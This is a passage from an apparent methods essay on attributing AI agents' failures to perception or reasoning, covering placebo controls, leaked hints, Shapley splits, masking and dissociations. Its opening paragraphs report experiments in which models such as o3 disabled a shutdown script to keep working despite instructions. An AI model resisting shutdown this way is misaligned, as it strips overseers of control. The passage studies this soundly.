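A similar argument arose in 2025 over a much simpler experiment. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sometimes disabled the shutdown script and kept working, even when told to allow the shutdown. Many readers saw this as a sign of self-preservation.

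Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, but not which instruction took priority. In the researchers' tests, the resistance disappeared when they told the models clearly that the shutdown took priority.

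Palisade's researchers responded by testing more models and more wordings. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter et al., 2025) found that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly instructed not to. The rate reached 97% in some set-ups and varied with the clarity and position of the instruction. Models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which normally carries the developer's instructions.

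Both sides made the cue explicit by giving an order, which makes their results harder to interpret than a replay that adds only facts. A model that stops when plainly told to may have misunderstood its earlier instructions, or it may have understood them and preferred to finish the task whenever it had any latitude. The same ambiguity applies to the replays in which Mythos 5 was instructed not to attack. It obeyed in 22 of 25 samples, after 16 factual additions had made no difference. The equivalent of those additions in the shutdown experiment would be to leave the instructions unchanged and add only facts, such as that the operator needs the computer off and doesn't mind losing the remaining answers. A model that had merely misjudged what the operator wanted should then allow the shutdown.

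## Whether an aid supplies only what it is meant to

Many aids supply more than they are meant to. In the shutdown experiments, for example, the clarified instructions came with an order to comply. Similarly, a higher score for the shop agent after it gets a written description of the dashboard shows that misperception was the obstacle only if the description helped solely by supplying a correct reading.

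The table lists six possible side effects, each with a control that would reveal it.

| Side effect | How the dashboard description could have it | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks part of the answer | It mentions that the queue depends on the database | Withhold the logs and check whether the description still helps the agent find the order |
| Narrows the search | It covers only one of eight panels | Name the panel without reading it out |
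| Adds computing time | The agent writes more before it acts | Let the unaided agent use as many tokens |
| Changes the format | It adds a neat block of text to the prompt | Supply the same block with the readings left blank |
| Calls for more care | It implies that the dashboard matters | Tell the agent to check the dashboard carefully |
| Distracts | It pushes the logs into the background | Supply irrelevant text of the same length |

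Distraction can hide a real benefit, while the other side effects can pass for one.

### Placebo aids

A placebo aid matches a real one in length, form and position but lacks its useful content. Only the real aid's gain over the placebo can be credited to that content.

*Prompts Without Evidence* (Vu and Balloccu, 2026) tested 12 vision-language models on diagnosing mental illness and cognitive decline. One task was to distinguish people with major depression from people without it. The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of people with depression the model identifies with the share of its depression diagnoses that are correct.

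| What the model received | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Clinical record | 0.153 |
| Record, plus a statement that MRI brain scans are available | 0.728 |
| Record, statement, brain image and measurements | 0.723 |
| Record, plus a false statement that another type of scan is available | 0.702 |
| Record, plus a remark about the weather | 0.056 |

Merely mentioning the scans produced the whole gain, so an evaluator who compared only the bare record with the full set of brain data would have wrongly credited the model with reading scans. Once the scans were mentioned, the model gave a higher probability of depression to both patients and non-patients, so it had probably been too reluctant to diagnose. It must also have used the records to tell people apart, because diagnosing everyone with depression would score only about 0.57.

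The weather remark would have been a poor placebo because it doesn't suggest that a scan exists. A placebo controls only for the side effects it shares with the real aid, so an evaluator may need more than one placebo. The larger models changed little on this task, and the placebo would have mattered much less for them.

Researchers have tested reasoning scaffolds against placebos before. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) studied ReAct prompts, whose worked examples include thoughts about what to do next. They replaced those thoughts with advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. The models, all now superseded, did about as well with this advice as with the original thoughts.

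A control for one task can be a real aid for another. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026) reports that numbering the items in a picture improved accuracy at counting shapes by 11.3%, while shading improved it by 1.7% and grid lines reduced it by 4.1%. Extra marks alone therefore can't explain the gain from numbering. Numbering might leak the answer, because the highest number equals the count if each shape has its own number. But the same pattern appeared when models ranked clocks, so a leak is probably not the full explanation.

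### Content or format

Format alone can change a score considerably. In Gringras's safety test, open answers scored 19.6 points above multiple choice on the sycophancy items, but 1.0 point below it on factual recall. Because the effect varies by task, a format control has to use the same tasks as the aid.

*Beyond Direct Gains*, by He, Dai and colleagues, proposes five matched conditions for testing hints that name a relevant concept: no scaffold, format only, a helpful concept, a misleading concept, and a wrong fact. The format-only condition shows the effect of merely including a block formatted like a scaffold. The misleading-concept and wrong-fact conditions show how easily plausible but unsuitable information influences a model.

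He and colleagues applied the protocol to 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems, each in three randomised versions, to see whether a gain held across versions of the same problem. Helpful concepts beat the format-only control in most of the nine settings, but by only 1.22 points on average. They decline to attribute this difference purely to the concept's meaning. Their caution is sensible, since a real concept may also narrow the search or prompt the model to write more, which the control's empty block does not do.

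İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, ran a similar test on a fashionable coding prompt. The prompt tells a model to treat its program as a conjecture and attack it with severe tests, following the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific claim earns its standing by surviving serious attempts to refute it. İşcan compared this prompt with a version that kept only the Popperian headings, and with a placebo of equal length that gave ordinary programming advice. İşcan registered the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting data, and scored the programs by running them.

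| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one attempt | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, best of eight attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No added instructions | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Full Popperian prompt | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Headings only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |

The results for Sonnet are not very informative, because a model that starts at 95.1% can hardly improve by five points, the threshold İşcan had set. A pilot on seven problems had suggested a gain of 14 points, but it disappeared in the full sample of 163.

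The tiny Qwen model had plenty of room to improve, and the full prompt raised its score by 22 points. The headings alone raised it by the same amount, and the placebo by nearly as much. İşcan concludes that the gain came from the prompt's structure and not its Popperian procedure. The data are consistent with that, but the 95% interval for the full prompt's advantage over the placebo runs from −4.3 to 9.2 points, so a modest benefit remains possible.

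"Structure" may also just mean correct output formatting here. The headings came with a specification of the output format, and the grader failed any answer from which it couldn't extract the required function. The small model may therefore have written more usable answers without writing better programs. Counting failed extractions separately in each condition would settle this.

Format can also inflate a score by influencing the grader. In an exploratory part of the study, a language model scored answers against a rubric. It gave 10 out of 20 for substance to a text that contained Popperian labels but no code or procedure. Real answers written with similar instructions averaged 14.

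### Splitting the gain from a second pass

Developers often have one model review another's draft, and they credit any improvement to error correction. In *Revision or Re-Solving?*, Ning, Li and Yu (2026) use four conditions to split this gain into three parts. The table shows results for one of their two pairs of older models on 198 graduate-level science questions and 1,054 programming problems.

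| Condition | Science | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini answers alone | 33.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemini Flash answers alone | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemini Flash reviews an empty draft | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Gemini Flash reviews GPT-4o-mini's draft | 87.4% | 78.1% |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the effects of re-solving (having the stronger model start afresh), scaffold and content, in that order. On the science questions, these effects are +56.6, +0.5 and −3.0 points. Gemini Flash did at least as well without seeing the draft, although review appears to raise the score by 54 points.

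On the programming problems, the effects were +14.6, +42.9 and −7.9. Compared with an empty draft, GPT-4o-mini's drafts did harm, fixing 44 problems and breaking 127. Ning and colleagues suggest that weak code anchors the reviewer to bad choices. When the roles were reversed, good drafts helped. GPT-4o-mini solved 26.5% of the problems with an empty draft and 51.6% with one from Gemini Flash.

The empty draft kept the name of the required function where there was one, which might have given the model useful information. When Ning and colleagues replaced the draft with a generic stub, success fell only from 86.0% to 85.1%, so the name explains almost none of the scaffold effect.

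The 42.9 points still combine the effects of several changes. The model working alone was told to return only code, while the reviewer was also told to look carefully for errors. Some of the "scaffold" effect may therefore come from more care or more computation. Telling the solo model to be equally careful, and recording how much the model writes in each condition, would help separate these effects.

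Computation can also change a score by determining whether a model finishes. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models that had received extra training with the models they started from. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in scores came from changes in how often the models finished, not in how often their finished answers were correct. An aid that shortens or lengthens a model's reasoning can change scores in the same way, so an evaluator should report unfinished runs separately from wrong answers.

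### Leaks and the strength of the model

Skill cards are short pieces of procedural advice distilled from solved problems. A system retrieves the cards that seem relevant to a new problem and shows them to the model with it. *Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* reports that cards raised mathematics scores by 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and only 0.6 for GPT-5.5. This pattern might suggest that the weaker models lacked methods the strongest already knew.

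However, the gains disappeared when the researchers removed the "exact source cards", presumably those distilled from the test problem's own solution. GPT-5.5 then scored 2.6 points lower than it did with no cards. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from leaked solutions. Deleting every card whose source is the problem under test is an easy control for this.

For GPT-5.5, lower-ranked and random cards tended to break more answers than they fixed, as some of the harnesses did for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Manual checks showed that many failures came from advice that only partly applied and introduced, for example, a different convention or an irrelevant special case.

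Starace's results on GAIA showed that stronger models do not always depend less on help, so an evaluator has to run the controls on each model separately.

### Hints written after the failures

Evaluators often read a model's failed runs, guess what it lacked, write a hint to supply it, and rerun the same tasks. A gain may not confirm the guess, because the hint may contain details that suit only those tasks, and a researcher who tries several hints can report the one that happened to work.

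Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) tested for this problem in *SciResearch-Eval*. In their benchmark, an agent measures the thermal properties of a simulated material. It designs its own heating experiments and fits the results with a simulator that may leave out some of the physics, such as a glued joint inside the sample. For each property, the agent reports a range meant to contain the true value with 95% probability. The score penalises wide ranges, but it penalises ranges that miss the true value much more heavily.

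When the simulator was missing some physics, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the truth 94% of the time, compared with 62% for Claude Opus 5.5. Weston and colleagues noticed that Astra designed experiments in which the flawed simulator was still accurate, for example by heating the sample gently. When they described this strategy in a hint, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 scored 2.5, 1.6 and 1.8 times better.

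The researchers had written the hint after studying Astra on the test tasks, so they preregistered a second experiment before its tasks existed. On 34 new tasks with missing physics, the improvements were 2.2, 1.7 and 1.7 times. The hint therefore helped beyond the tasks that had inspired it. The new tasks came from the same generator, though, so the replication doesn't show that the hint would help with other kinds of measurement.

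It also doesn't show why the hint works. A separate hint to widen their ranges didn't change the models' results, which is evidence that the strategy hint doesn't work simply by making them more cautious. Longer reasoning is harder to rule out. Without any hint, raising Opus's reasoning effort by one or two settings can improve its score as much as the strategy hint did, or more. At "high", its score was 2.9 times better than at the default, while its median output grew only from 3,500 to 5,100 tokens. At the maximum setting, the score was 23 times better. If the strategy hint also made Opus reason for longer, some of the benefit may have come from that, so an evaluator should compare the hinted runs with unaided runs of similar length.

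### Aids the model did not use

An aid may fail to help because the model never received all of it, so the lack of improvement doesn't by itself rule out the failure the aid was meant to fix. İşcan's full prompt was about 4,900 tokens long, and one way of running the small model would have silently cut it off at 2,048 tokens. İşcan noticed this and ran the model another way.

A model can also receive an aid and ignore it, as many agents ignored the solution files that Engländer and colleagues planted. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, gave 17 models, mostly older ones, a searchable library of written procedures. On the tasks where a model had retrieved a procedure, they compared its results with and without the library. Retrieval lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on one set of coding tasks by 15.9 points.

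The controls suggest that the procedures' content had little to do with the drop. Irrelevant procedures lowered success by 15.1 points, filler text by 10.2 and corrupted procedures by 9.1. If the model had been following the procedures, corrupting them should have lowered success further. Cho and Park also had GPT-5.5 label 85 cases, drawn from two models, where the model succeeded at a task without the library and failed with it. Most often, the final answer showed no clear sign that the model had used what it retrieved. The drop is weak evidence about whether the models needed procedural knowledge, because they seldom seem to have applied the procedures.

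An evaluator also can't measure an aid's benefit by comparing tasks where a model used it with tasks where it didn't. In one sample, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on tasks where it retrieved a procedure than on the others, because it retrieved procedures more often for easier tasks. On the tasks where it retrieved one, it scored 9.1 points lower than it did without the library of procedures.

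*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) warns against treating visible use of a skill, conformity to its procedure and a change in the outcome as interchangeable. The strategy hint in SciResearch-Eval shows why an evaluator should record them separately. With the hint, Opus and Sonnet ran gentle experiments in nearly every attempt, so they had clearly acted on it. Yet the share of their ranges that contained the truth rose by only 4 points for Opus and not at all for Sonnet. Their estimates moved closer to the truth, but their ranges also narrowed. Because the models followed the advice, the hint's small effect shows that lacking the strategy was not their only problem.

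## How much of a gap belongs to each capability

Suppose the dashboard description passes every control, so its whole effect comes from giving the shop agent a correct reading. The evaluator then knows that misreading causes some of the agent's failures. A developer who can make only one improvement also needs to know how many failures come from misreading and how many from inferring the wrong restart order. Evaluators usually subtract one success rate from another to find out, but the same four success rates can support very different answers.

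### The subtraction argument

An evaluator who attributes 20 points of a shortfall to perception has usually subtracted the unaided success rate from the rate with correct observations. The difference measures the cost of poor perception only under three assumptions:

- Perception and reasoning are separable, so one can change without the other.
- The aid makes perception perfect and leaves reasoning alone.
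- The effects add, so perfect perception is worth the same number of points whether the agent reasons well or badly.

Subtraction of this kind goes back to 1868, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used it to time mental operations. He compared three tasks, which Hanover College's *Reaction Time* labels a, b and c. In task a, the same signal always calls for the same response. In task c, several signals may appear but the person responds to only one, so they must identify the signal first. In task b, each signal has its own response, so the person must also choose between responses. If task a took 200 milliseconds, task c 240 and task b 290, identifying the signal would take 40 milliseconds (c minus a) and choosing the response 50 (b minus c).

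The calculation assumes "pure insertion", meaning that adding an operation leaves the others unchanged. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, notes that users of the method have often left this assumption untested. It could easily be false, because people who don't know which signal is coming may prepare their hands less fully. Subtraction would then count the slower hand movement as identification time. An oracle observation reverses Donders' method by removing an operation instead of inserting one. It has the same problem if the description also changes how the agent reasons, as impure aids do.

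Brain researchers later subtracted scans in the same way. *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996) rejects pure insertion for the brain, based on an experiment on naming objects. Retrieving a name did not by itself activate a region at the base of the temporal lobe, but it strongly changed how that region responded to objects. Subtraction assumes no such interaction exists. The paper recommends factorial designs, which test every combination of the components and so can measure interactions. The shop task has a factorial design, since its four runs cover neither aid, each aid alone, and both together.

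Sternberg had proposed another remedy in *The discovery of processing stages* (1969). The additive-factor method keeps every operation in the task and makes some of them harder. An experimenter might blur the signal, make the pairing of signals and responses less natural, or do both. If doing both adds a delay equal to the sum of the two separate delays, that supports the idea that identification and choice are separate stages. In the shop, the evaluator could test the agent on every combination of a sharp or blurred screenshot and a large or small set of old logs. The agent would still have to read and infer in all four conditions.

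However, additive effects are weaker evidence of separate stages than they seem. Henson (2011) points out in *How to discover modules in mind and brain* that although separate stages may produce additive effects, finding such effects doesn't imply that the stages are separate. A single process whose workload is the sum of the two difficulties would give the same result.

A hint ladder can't test additivity. Sternberg shows that when each condition adds something to the one before, the steps always sum to the total by algebra. So the gains at each stage of the Brazilian bar exam ladder would add up exactly to the total gain, whatever the models were doing. To test additivity, the evaluator would have to supply the later hints without the earlier ones.

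### One agent, two answers

Suppose the shop agent reads the dashboard correctly in 50% of runs and infers the right restart order in 40%, and the two are independent. It must do both to restore the shop, so it succeeds in 20% of runs (0.5 × 0.4). Supplying only the correct reading raises its success rate to 40%, supplying only the restart order raises it to 50%, and supplying both raises it to 100%.

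Perception accounts for 20 points of the gap if the evaluator supplies the reading first (from 20% to 40%) and 50 points if the evaluator supplies it last (from 50% to 100%). Reasoning accounts for the remaining 60 points in the first case and 30 in the second. Sorting 100 unaided runs by what went wrong shows why the split depends on the order.

| | Right order | Wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
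| Correct reading | 20 | 30 |
| Misreading | 20 | 30 |

Of the 80 failures, 20 need only the reading, 30 need only the order, and 30 need both. The runs that need both count toward whichever aid is added last. They also account for the interaction between the aids, which together add 80 points, 30 more than the sum of their separate effects.

A common way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them. This average is called a Shapley value, after the economist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing a joint payoff among partners. Here perception gets (20 + 50)/2, or 35 points, and reasoning gets (30 + 60)/2, or 45. These shares add up to the full 80 points, unlike the two "first" figures or the two "last" figures. The evaluator has to run every combination of aids, so the number of conditions doubles with each added aid and reaches 32 for five aids.

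The average of 35 points is a fair way to divide credit but a poor prediction of what a repair will achieve. A developer who fixes only the reading gains 20 points, and one who has already fixed the order gains 50 by fixing the reading. The average can also hide the harm a module does on its own. In the Candy Crush experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the perception module has a Shapley value of about +103, although it lowered o4-mini's score by 79 on its own and raised it by 285 only when the model also had the memory module.

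### Whether the aids interact depends on the scale

The 30-point interaction disappears if the evaluator compares ratios instead of differences. Supplying the reading doubles the success rate in both cases, from 20% to 40% and from 50% to 100%, so the effects add exactly on a logarithmic scale. Sternberg describes this as a general rule that if the contributions of two processes multiply to give a score, their effects on the logarithm of the score add.

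So the same four numbers show an interaction between the aids in points but not in logarithms. The logarithmic scale suits a task in which every step must succeed, because independent steps show no interaction on that scale. A developer who cares about how many shops get restored needs the results in points.

The multiplication rule also requires the steps to succeed and fail independently. Suppose some outages have both a clear dashboard and informative logs, while others have neither. The agent could still read correctly in 50% of runs and infer correctly in 40%, but do both in 30% instead of 20%. The four success rates would be 30%, 40%, 50% and 100%. Supplying the reading would multiply success by 1.33 on its own and by 2 once the agent had the order. An evaluator might take this as evidence that better reading improves reasoning, when the only cause is that outages that are easy to read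 also tend to be easy to reason about.

*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) explains the scale problem with an imaginary memory experiment. People in two conditions take a test after 5 or 20 seconds, and the share of correct answers falls further in one condition. The test measures only the probability of a correct answer. Depending on how the quality of the memory translates into that probability, forgetting in that condition could be faster, slower or the same, though a researcher would probably report that it was faster.

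If the researcher assumes only that better memory always gives a better score, they can trust only crossover interactions, in which an aid helps in one condition and harms in another. The Candy Crush result is a crossover, so it would survive any change of scale that keeps scores in the same order, provided it isn't just noise from three runs per condition. The shop agent's interaction could disappear under such a change, because each aid helps whether or not the other is present.

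An experiment with two factors at two levels yields three effects, one for each factor and one for the interaction. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) go further and argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the shop example, the smallest is the interaction.

### Dividing the gain on Visual Cipher Bench

Hong and colleagues ran the four conditions needed for this calculation on ten picture puzzles. The success rate was 12.2% without hints, 16.7% with the representation hint, 51.1% with the rule hint and 57.8% with both. The paper doesn't divide the gain between the hints, but readers can easily do so from these rates.

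| Hint | Gain when added first | Gain when added last | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representation | 4.4 points | 6.7 points | 5.6 points |
| Rule | 38.9 points | 41.1 points | 40.0 points |

The order hardly matters here, because the rule accounts for several times as much of the gap as the representation either way. This comparison is therefore much more reliable than the one between the shop agent's two abilities.

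The data are too limited to show whether the two hints reinforce each other or overlap. The interaction is +2.2 points, which suggests slight reinforcement. But the representation hint multiplies the success rate by 1.36 without the rule and by only 1.13 with it, so the interaction is negative on the logarithmic scale, which suggests overlap. With 90 runs per condition, 2.2 points is two successes, both from GPT-6 Astra. Even if all the runs are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the interaction is about −16 to +20 points, and ten puzzles are a small sample to generalise from.

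Relabeling the result as "perception 5.6, reasoning 40" would also be wrong. A model could follow the representation hint and still misread a symbol, and the rule hint also helps with noticing.

The 40-point average also depends on the mix of puzzles. The same calculation for each kind of puzzle attributes 85 points to the rule on rule induction, 25 on knowledge, 22 on spatial and 17 on logic puzzles. If the benchmark had more logic puzzles, the rule's share would be smaller even with the same models.

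With both hints, 42.2% of attempts still failed, so neither share includes them. The rule therefore accounts for 88% of the gain but only 46% of the original failures. A reader who sees only the 88% figure could easily conclude that finding the rule is almost the whole problem.

### Early failures hide later ones

An agent that misreads the dashboard usually fails before anyone can tell whether it would have inferred the right order. This is called masking, where an early failure hides a later one. Because of masking, how much of the gap is attributed to each capability depends largely on the evaluator's rule for assigning blame. Four reasonable rules produce four different answers for the shop agent's 80 failures.

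| Rule | Perception | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charge the earliest error | 50 | 30 |
| Charge the latest error | 20 | 60 |
| Average over both orders | 35 | 45 |
| Count only failures that one aid can fix alone | 20 | 30 |

The earliest-error rule makes perception look like the larger problem, although the agent reads correctly more often than it infers correctly. The rule attributes 62.5% of all failures to perception, but correct observations alone would remove only 25% of all failures, so a developer who relied on the larger figure would overestimate the benefit of fixing perception.

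Masking also makes the later ability seem to get worse as the earlier one improves. When the agent is given correct readings, its reasoning failures rise from 30 to 60 per 100 runs, even though its reasoning hasn't changed.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) report an increase of this kind in *Three Roles, One Model*. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 168 AppWorld errands. Their harness used the same model in two extra roles, one to summarise the history while preserving details such as passwords and one to check the agent's code against the documentation. With a compressed version of the model, the harness raised the number of completed errands from 5 to 10.

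GPT-4o labeled each failed errand with one primary type of failure. Failures from passing the wrong parameters to an app fell from 29 to 15, while reasoning and planning failures rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues conclude that the harness had removed mechanical failures that previously hid the model's weak planning, and that its reasoning had not become worse.

A rough check supports them. Planning decided the outcome only on errands that ended in success or in a planning failure. Of these, planning failed on 43 of 48 without the harness and 54 of 64 with it, so the planning failure rate fell slightly, from 90% to 84%.

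The evidence is modest, because an increase from 43 to 54 could be chance and a single label can't record a second fault. The harness may also have caused some new errors. The checking role could not see the history, and on the hardest errands it sometimes invented placeholders for information the agent had already obtained.

The visual puzzles of Wang and colleagues show masking more clearly. On Mini-ARC, supplying descriptions raised the number of reasoning failures from 5 to 13. By the researchers' labels, the model read 11 of the 50 puzzles correctly without descriptions and 26 with them. It failed at reasoning on about half of the correctly read puzzles both times (5 of 11 and 13 of 26), so reasoning failures increased because more puzzles reached the reasoning step.

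The same rates can be used to estimate how much the earliest-error rule inflated perception's share. The rule attributed 39 of the 44 unaided failures to perception. If the model would have failed at reasoning on the misread puzzles as often as on the others, it would have failed about 18 of those 39 puzzles even with perfect reading. The misread puzzles may have been harder, which would raise that number.

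### Floors and ceilings

An obstacle that almost always causes failure can hide the effects of aids for other problems, which is called a floor effect. If the shop agent also loses its place in 98% of runs, its success rates across the four conditions fall to 0.4%, 0.8%, 1% and 2%. With 50 runs per condition, the evaluator will probably see almost nothing but failures and may conclude that neither reading nor inference matters. Giving the agent a running list of completed steps in every condition would raise the scores enough to show the effects of the other two aids.

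The harder AppWorld errands have this problem. The uncompressed Qwen3-8B completed none at the two harder levels, with or without the harness. The harness may have removed a real obstacle and left another. At the middle level, McClendon and colleagues report that adding the summariser doubled the compressed model's success from 2.1% to 4.2%, but the difference is one errand.

Multiple-choice tests have a higher floor because a model can guess. Suppose the grader asks the shop agent to pick the right repair from four options, and the agent guesses at random whenever it would otherwise fail. Its success rates become 40%, 55%, 62.5% and 100%. The reading then multiplies success by 1.375 on its own and by 1.6 after the order, so guessing alone creates an interaction on the logarithmic scale. The correction for questions answered without the picture also works here if the 25% chance of a lucky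 guess replaces the score without pictures. It recovers the original 20%, 40%, 50% and 100%, but only if the model guesses at random when it doesn't know.

At the other end, a ceiling effect can make two aids look redundant. If one aid raises the score to 98%, the next can add at most two percentage points, even if it corrects a different fault. The remedy is to use harder tasks. Changing the scale isn't enough, because Loftus's rules for interpreting interactions assume that no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

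### Dissociations

Researchers often compare how two tasks respond to the same change instead of dividing up one score. If the change affects one task but not the other, the result is called a single dissociation. For example, blurring the pictures might lower a model's score on reading charts but not on written logic puzzles. That could mean the tasks depend on different abilities, or that the logic test is too insensitive to detect a change.

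A double dissociation adds a second change with the opposite pattern, such as irrelevant sentences that lower the logic score but not the chart score. Sternberg explains that the pair is stronger evidence because each test responds to one of the changes, which shows that neither test is simply insensitive and that both changes have some effect.

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) argue in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can produce this pattern, which is usually taken as evidence of two. Suppose a model's scores on an easy chart test and a hard logic test both depend only on how many tokens it has left for thinking. It has enough to answer nearly every chart question but too few to answer any logic question. A long prompt that uses up tokens lowers the chart score, but the logic score is already zero and can't fall. A larger token allowance raises the logic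 score, but the chart score has almost no room to rise. An evaluator who overlooked tokens could report separate abilities for charts and logic.

Dunn and Kirsner propose looking instead for a reversed association, in which the two scores move in the same direction in one comparison between conditions and in opposite directions in another. A single underlying resource can't produce both patterns if each score always rises, or always falls, with the amount of that resource. Henson points out that even a crossover interaction on one score can come from a single process, so the evaluator needs at least two measures.

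The results of Hong and colleagues technically contain a reversed association. The rule hint raised success on both logic and knowledge puzzles, whereas the representation hint raised it on logic puzzles and lowered it on knowledge puzzles. But the drop was from 3 successes to 2 in 18 runs, so it may well be due to chance. Because a reversed association depends on the direction of every change, the evaluator has to establish each direction separately.

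Even a well-established reversed association implies less than its inventors claimed. Kadlec and van Rooij agree in *Beyond Existence* that it rules out a single process under the stated assumptions, but they show that the two processes need not be independent, since one may get worse as the other gets better. For example, a model that describes a picture in more detail may read it better but have less room left to reason. As the descriptions get more detailed, its score on a task that needs both abilities would first rise and then fall, even though improving either ability alone would always raise the score.

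A double dissociation may also reveal little about how a system is built. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematically damaging parts of a simple electrical system, and argues that the resulting double dissociations typically don't reveal its modules. It is less clear whether this applies to neural networks. Sternberg cites a 1995 disagreement in which one researcher found double dissociations after damaging a network with no separate modules, and others argued that this happens only in relatively small networks.

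Comparing tasks can also make a specific weakness look general. People who have lost sleep do worse on a wide range of tasks, which led some researchers to conclude that sleepiness impairs all thinking. But experiments that varied the difficulty of steps within one task suggested that lost sleep slowed people in identifying signals but not in choosing a response. Sternberg suggests that lost sleep may seem to impair all thinking because every task involves some perception. A model's poor vision could likewise be mistaken for poor reasoning.

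### What an evaluator can still claim

The assumption that perception and reasoning are separable is especially doubtful for a language model, because one network does both and they compete for the same tokens. But an evaluator can test the assumption by scoring each ability separately. Sternberg illustrates the method with an experiment on rats that learned to press a lever for food. When the food became available after 40 seconds instead of 20, pressing peaked 20 seconds later but at about the same rate. When food came on 80% of trials instead of 20%, the peak was 42 presses a minute higher but came at about the same time. Each change affected one measure and barely changed the other, which is good evidence that timing and response rate are controlled separately.

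For the shop agent, the two measures could be whether it transcribes the dashboard correctly and whether it infers the right order from the logs when given a correct transcript. Blurring the screenshot should lower only the reading score, and removing some of the logs should lower only the inference score. The evaluator has to show that the other score stays the same, using an experiment large enough to detect a change. If blurring the screenshot also lowered the inference score, the two abilities would not be separable in the required sense, and no method of dividing the gap between them would be sound.

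Language models are easier to test this way than people. The extra conditions of a factorial design take more computing time, but each run starts fresh, so practice and fatigue don't affect the scores. The evaluator can also repeat the experiment on easier tasks if the scores are near zero.

Some conclusions hold whether or not the effects are additive. If the agent reliably succeeds when given a correct reading, it can carry out the remaining steps from that reading. If one aid raises the score far more than another whichever is added first, as the rule hint did, its advantage doesn't depend on how the evaluator divides the interaction. If correct observations lower the score, as they may have in the Lockbox, changing the scale won't turn the loss into a gain, though the evaluator still needs enough runs to rule out chance.

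A useful report on the shop agent would give all four success rates and state that a correct reading adds 20 points on its own and 50 points when the agent also has the restart order.

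## Checking the attribution against what the model says and represents

The four success rates show which aids would help the shop agent, but not what went wrong in a particular unaided run. To learn that, an evaluator needs evidence of what the agent believed during that run. Such evidence can also reveal errors that don't show up in a score gap, such as o1's misreadings of the mechanical lock. It can come from the beliefs an agent states as it works, the rule it gives with its answer, or the activity inside the network.

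### A reference that sees only what the agent sees

Stated beliefs are the usual evidence for a knowing-doing gap. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) made an early measurement of the gap using bandit tasks, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payouts. A model had to calculate how promising each option was, with a bonus for options it had rarely tried. It identified the right option in its calculations 89% of the time, yet it often chose the best of the options it had already tried.

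The best choice is easy to compute in a bandit task, but harder when an agent makes months of decisions about a world it can only partly see, so the evaluator needs another way to tell how much a correct inference was worth. Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a test for this purpose in *STOCKTAKE*. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Six hidden factors affect its costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, batch quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each factor moves at random between normal and stressed conditions and produces weekly symptoms, some of them misleading. For example, the supplier's scorecard always reads one level better than the truth. Shipping a unit by sea normally costs $4 and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. The agent has to write a rationale with every order, which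 gives the researchers 26 statements of what it believed.

Comparing the agent with a policy that can read the hidden factors doesn't separate what the agent couldn't know from what it failed to act on. Suppose the agent spends $9,000 and that policy spends $6,000. Some of the $3,000 difference comes from problems that nobody could have detected in time from the symptoms. If the best policy limited to the agent's own observations would have spent $7,000, then missing information accounts for $1,000 of the difference, and only the other $2,000 can reflect the agent's mistakes.

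Deb and Krishnan's reference policy therefore receives the same weekly dashboard as the agent. For each factor it keeps a probability for every possible condition x and updates it by Bayes' rule when a new symptom y arrives:

new probability of x ∝ P(y given x) × Σ P(x given x′) × old probability of x′

The sum runs over the conditions x′ the factor could have been in a week earlier. The policy then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short menu of actions against them and takes the cheapest. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule, the floor, which tops up the stock to a fixed level each week and reads no symptoms. An agent's skill is

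(floor's cost − agent's cost) / (floor's cost − reference's cost)

In one of the 50 simulated histories, the floor spent $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude spent $562 less than the floor and the reference spent $2,169 less, so Claude's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average delay (weeks) | Mean skill | Histories in which it beat the floor |
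| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

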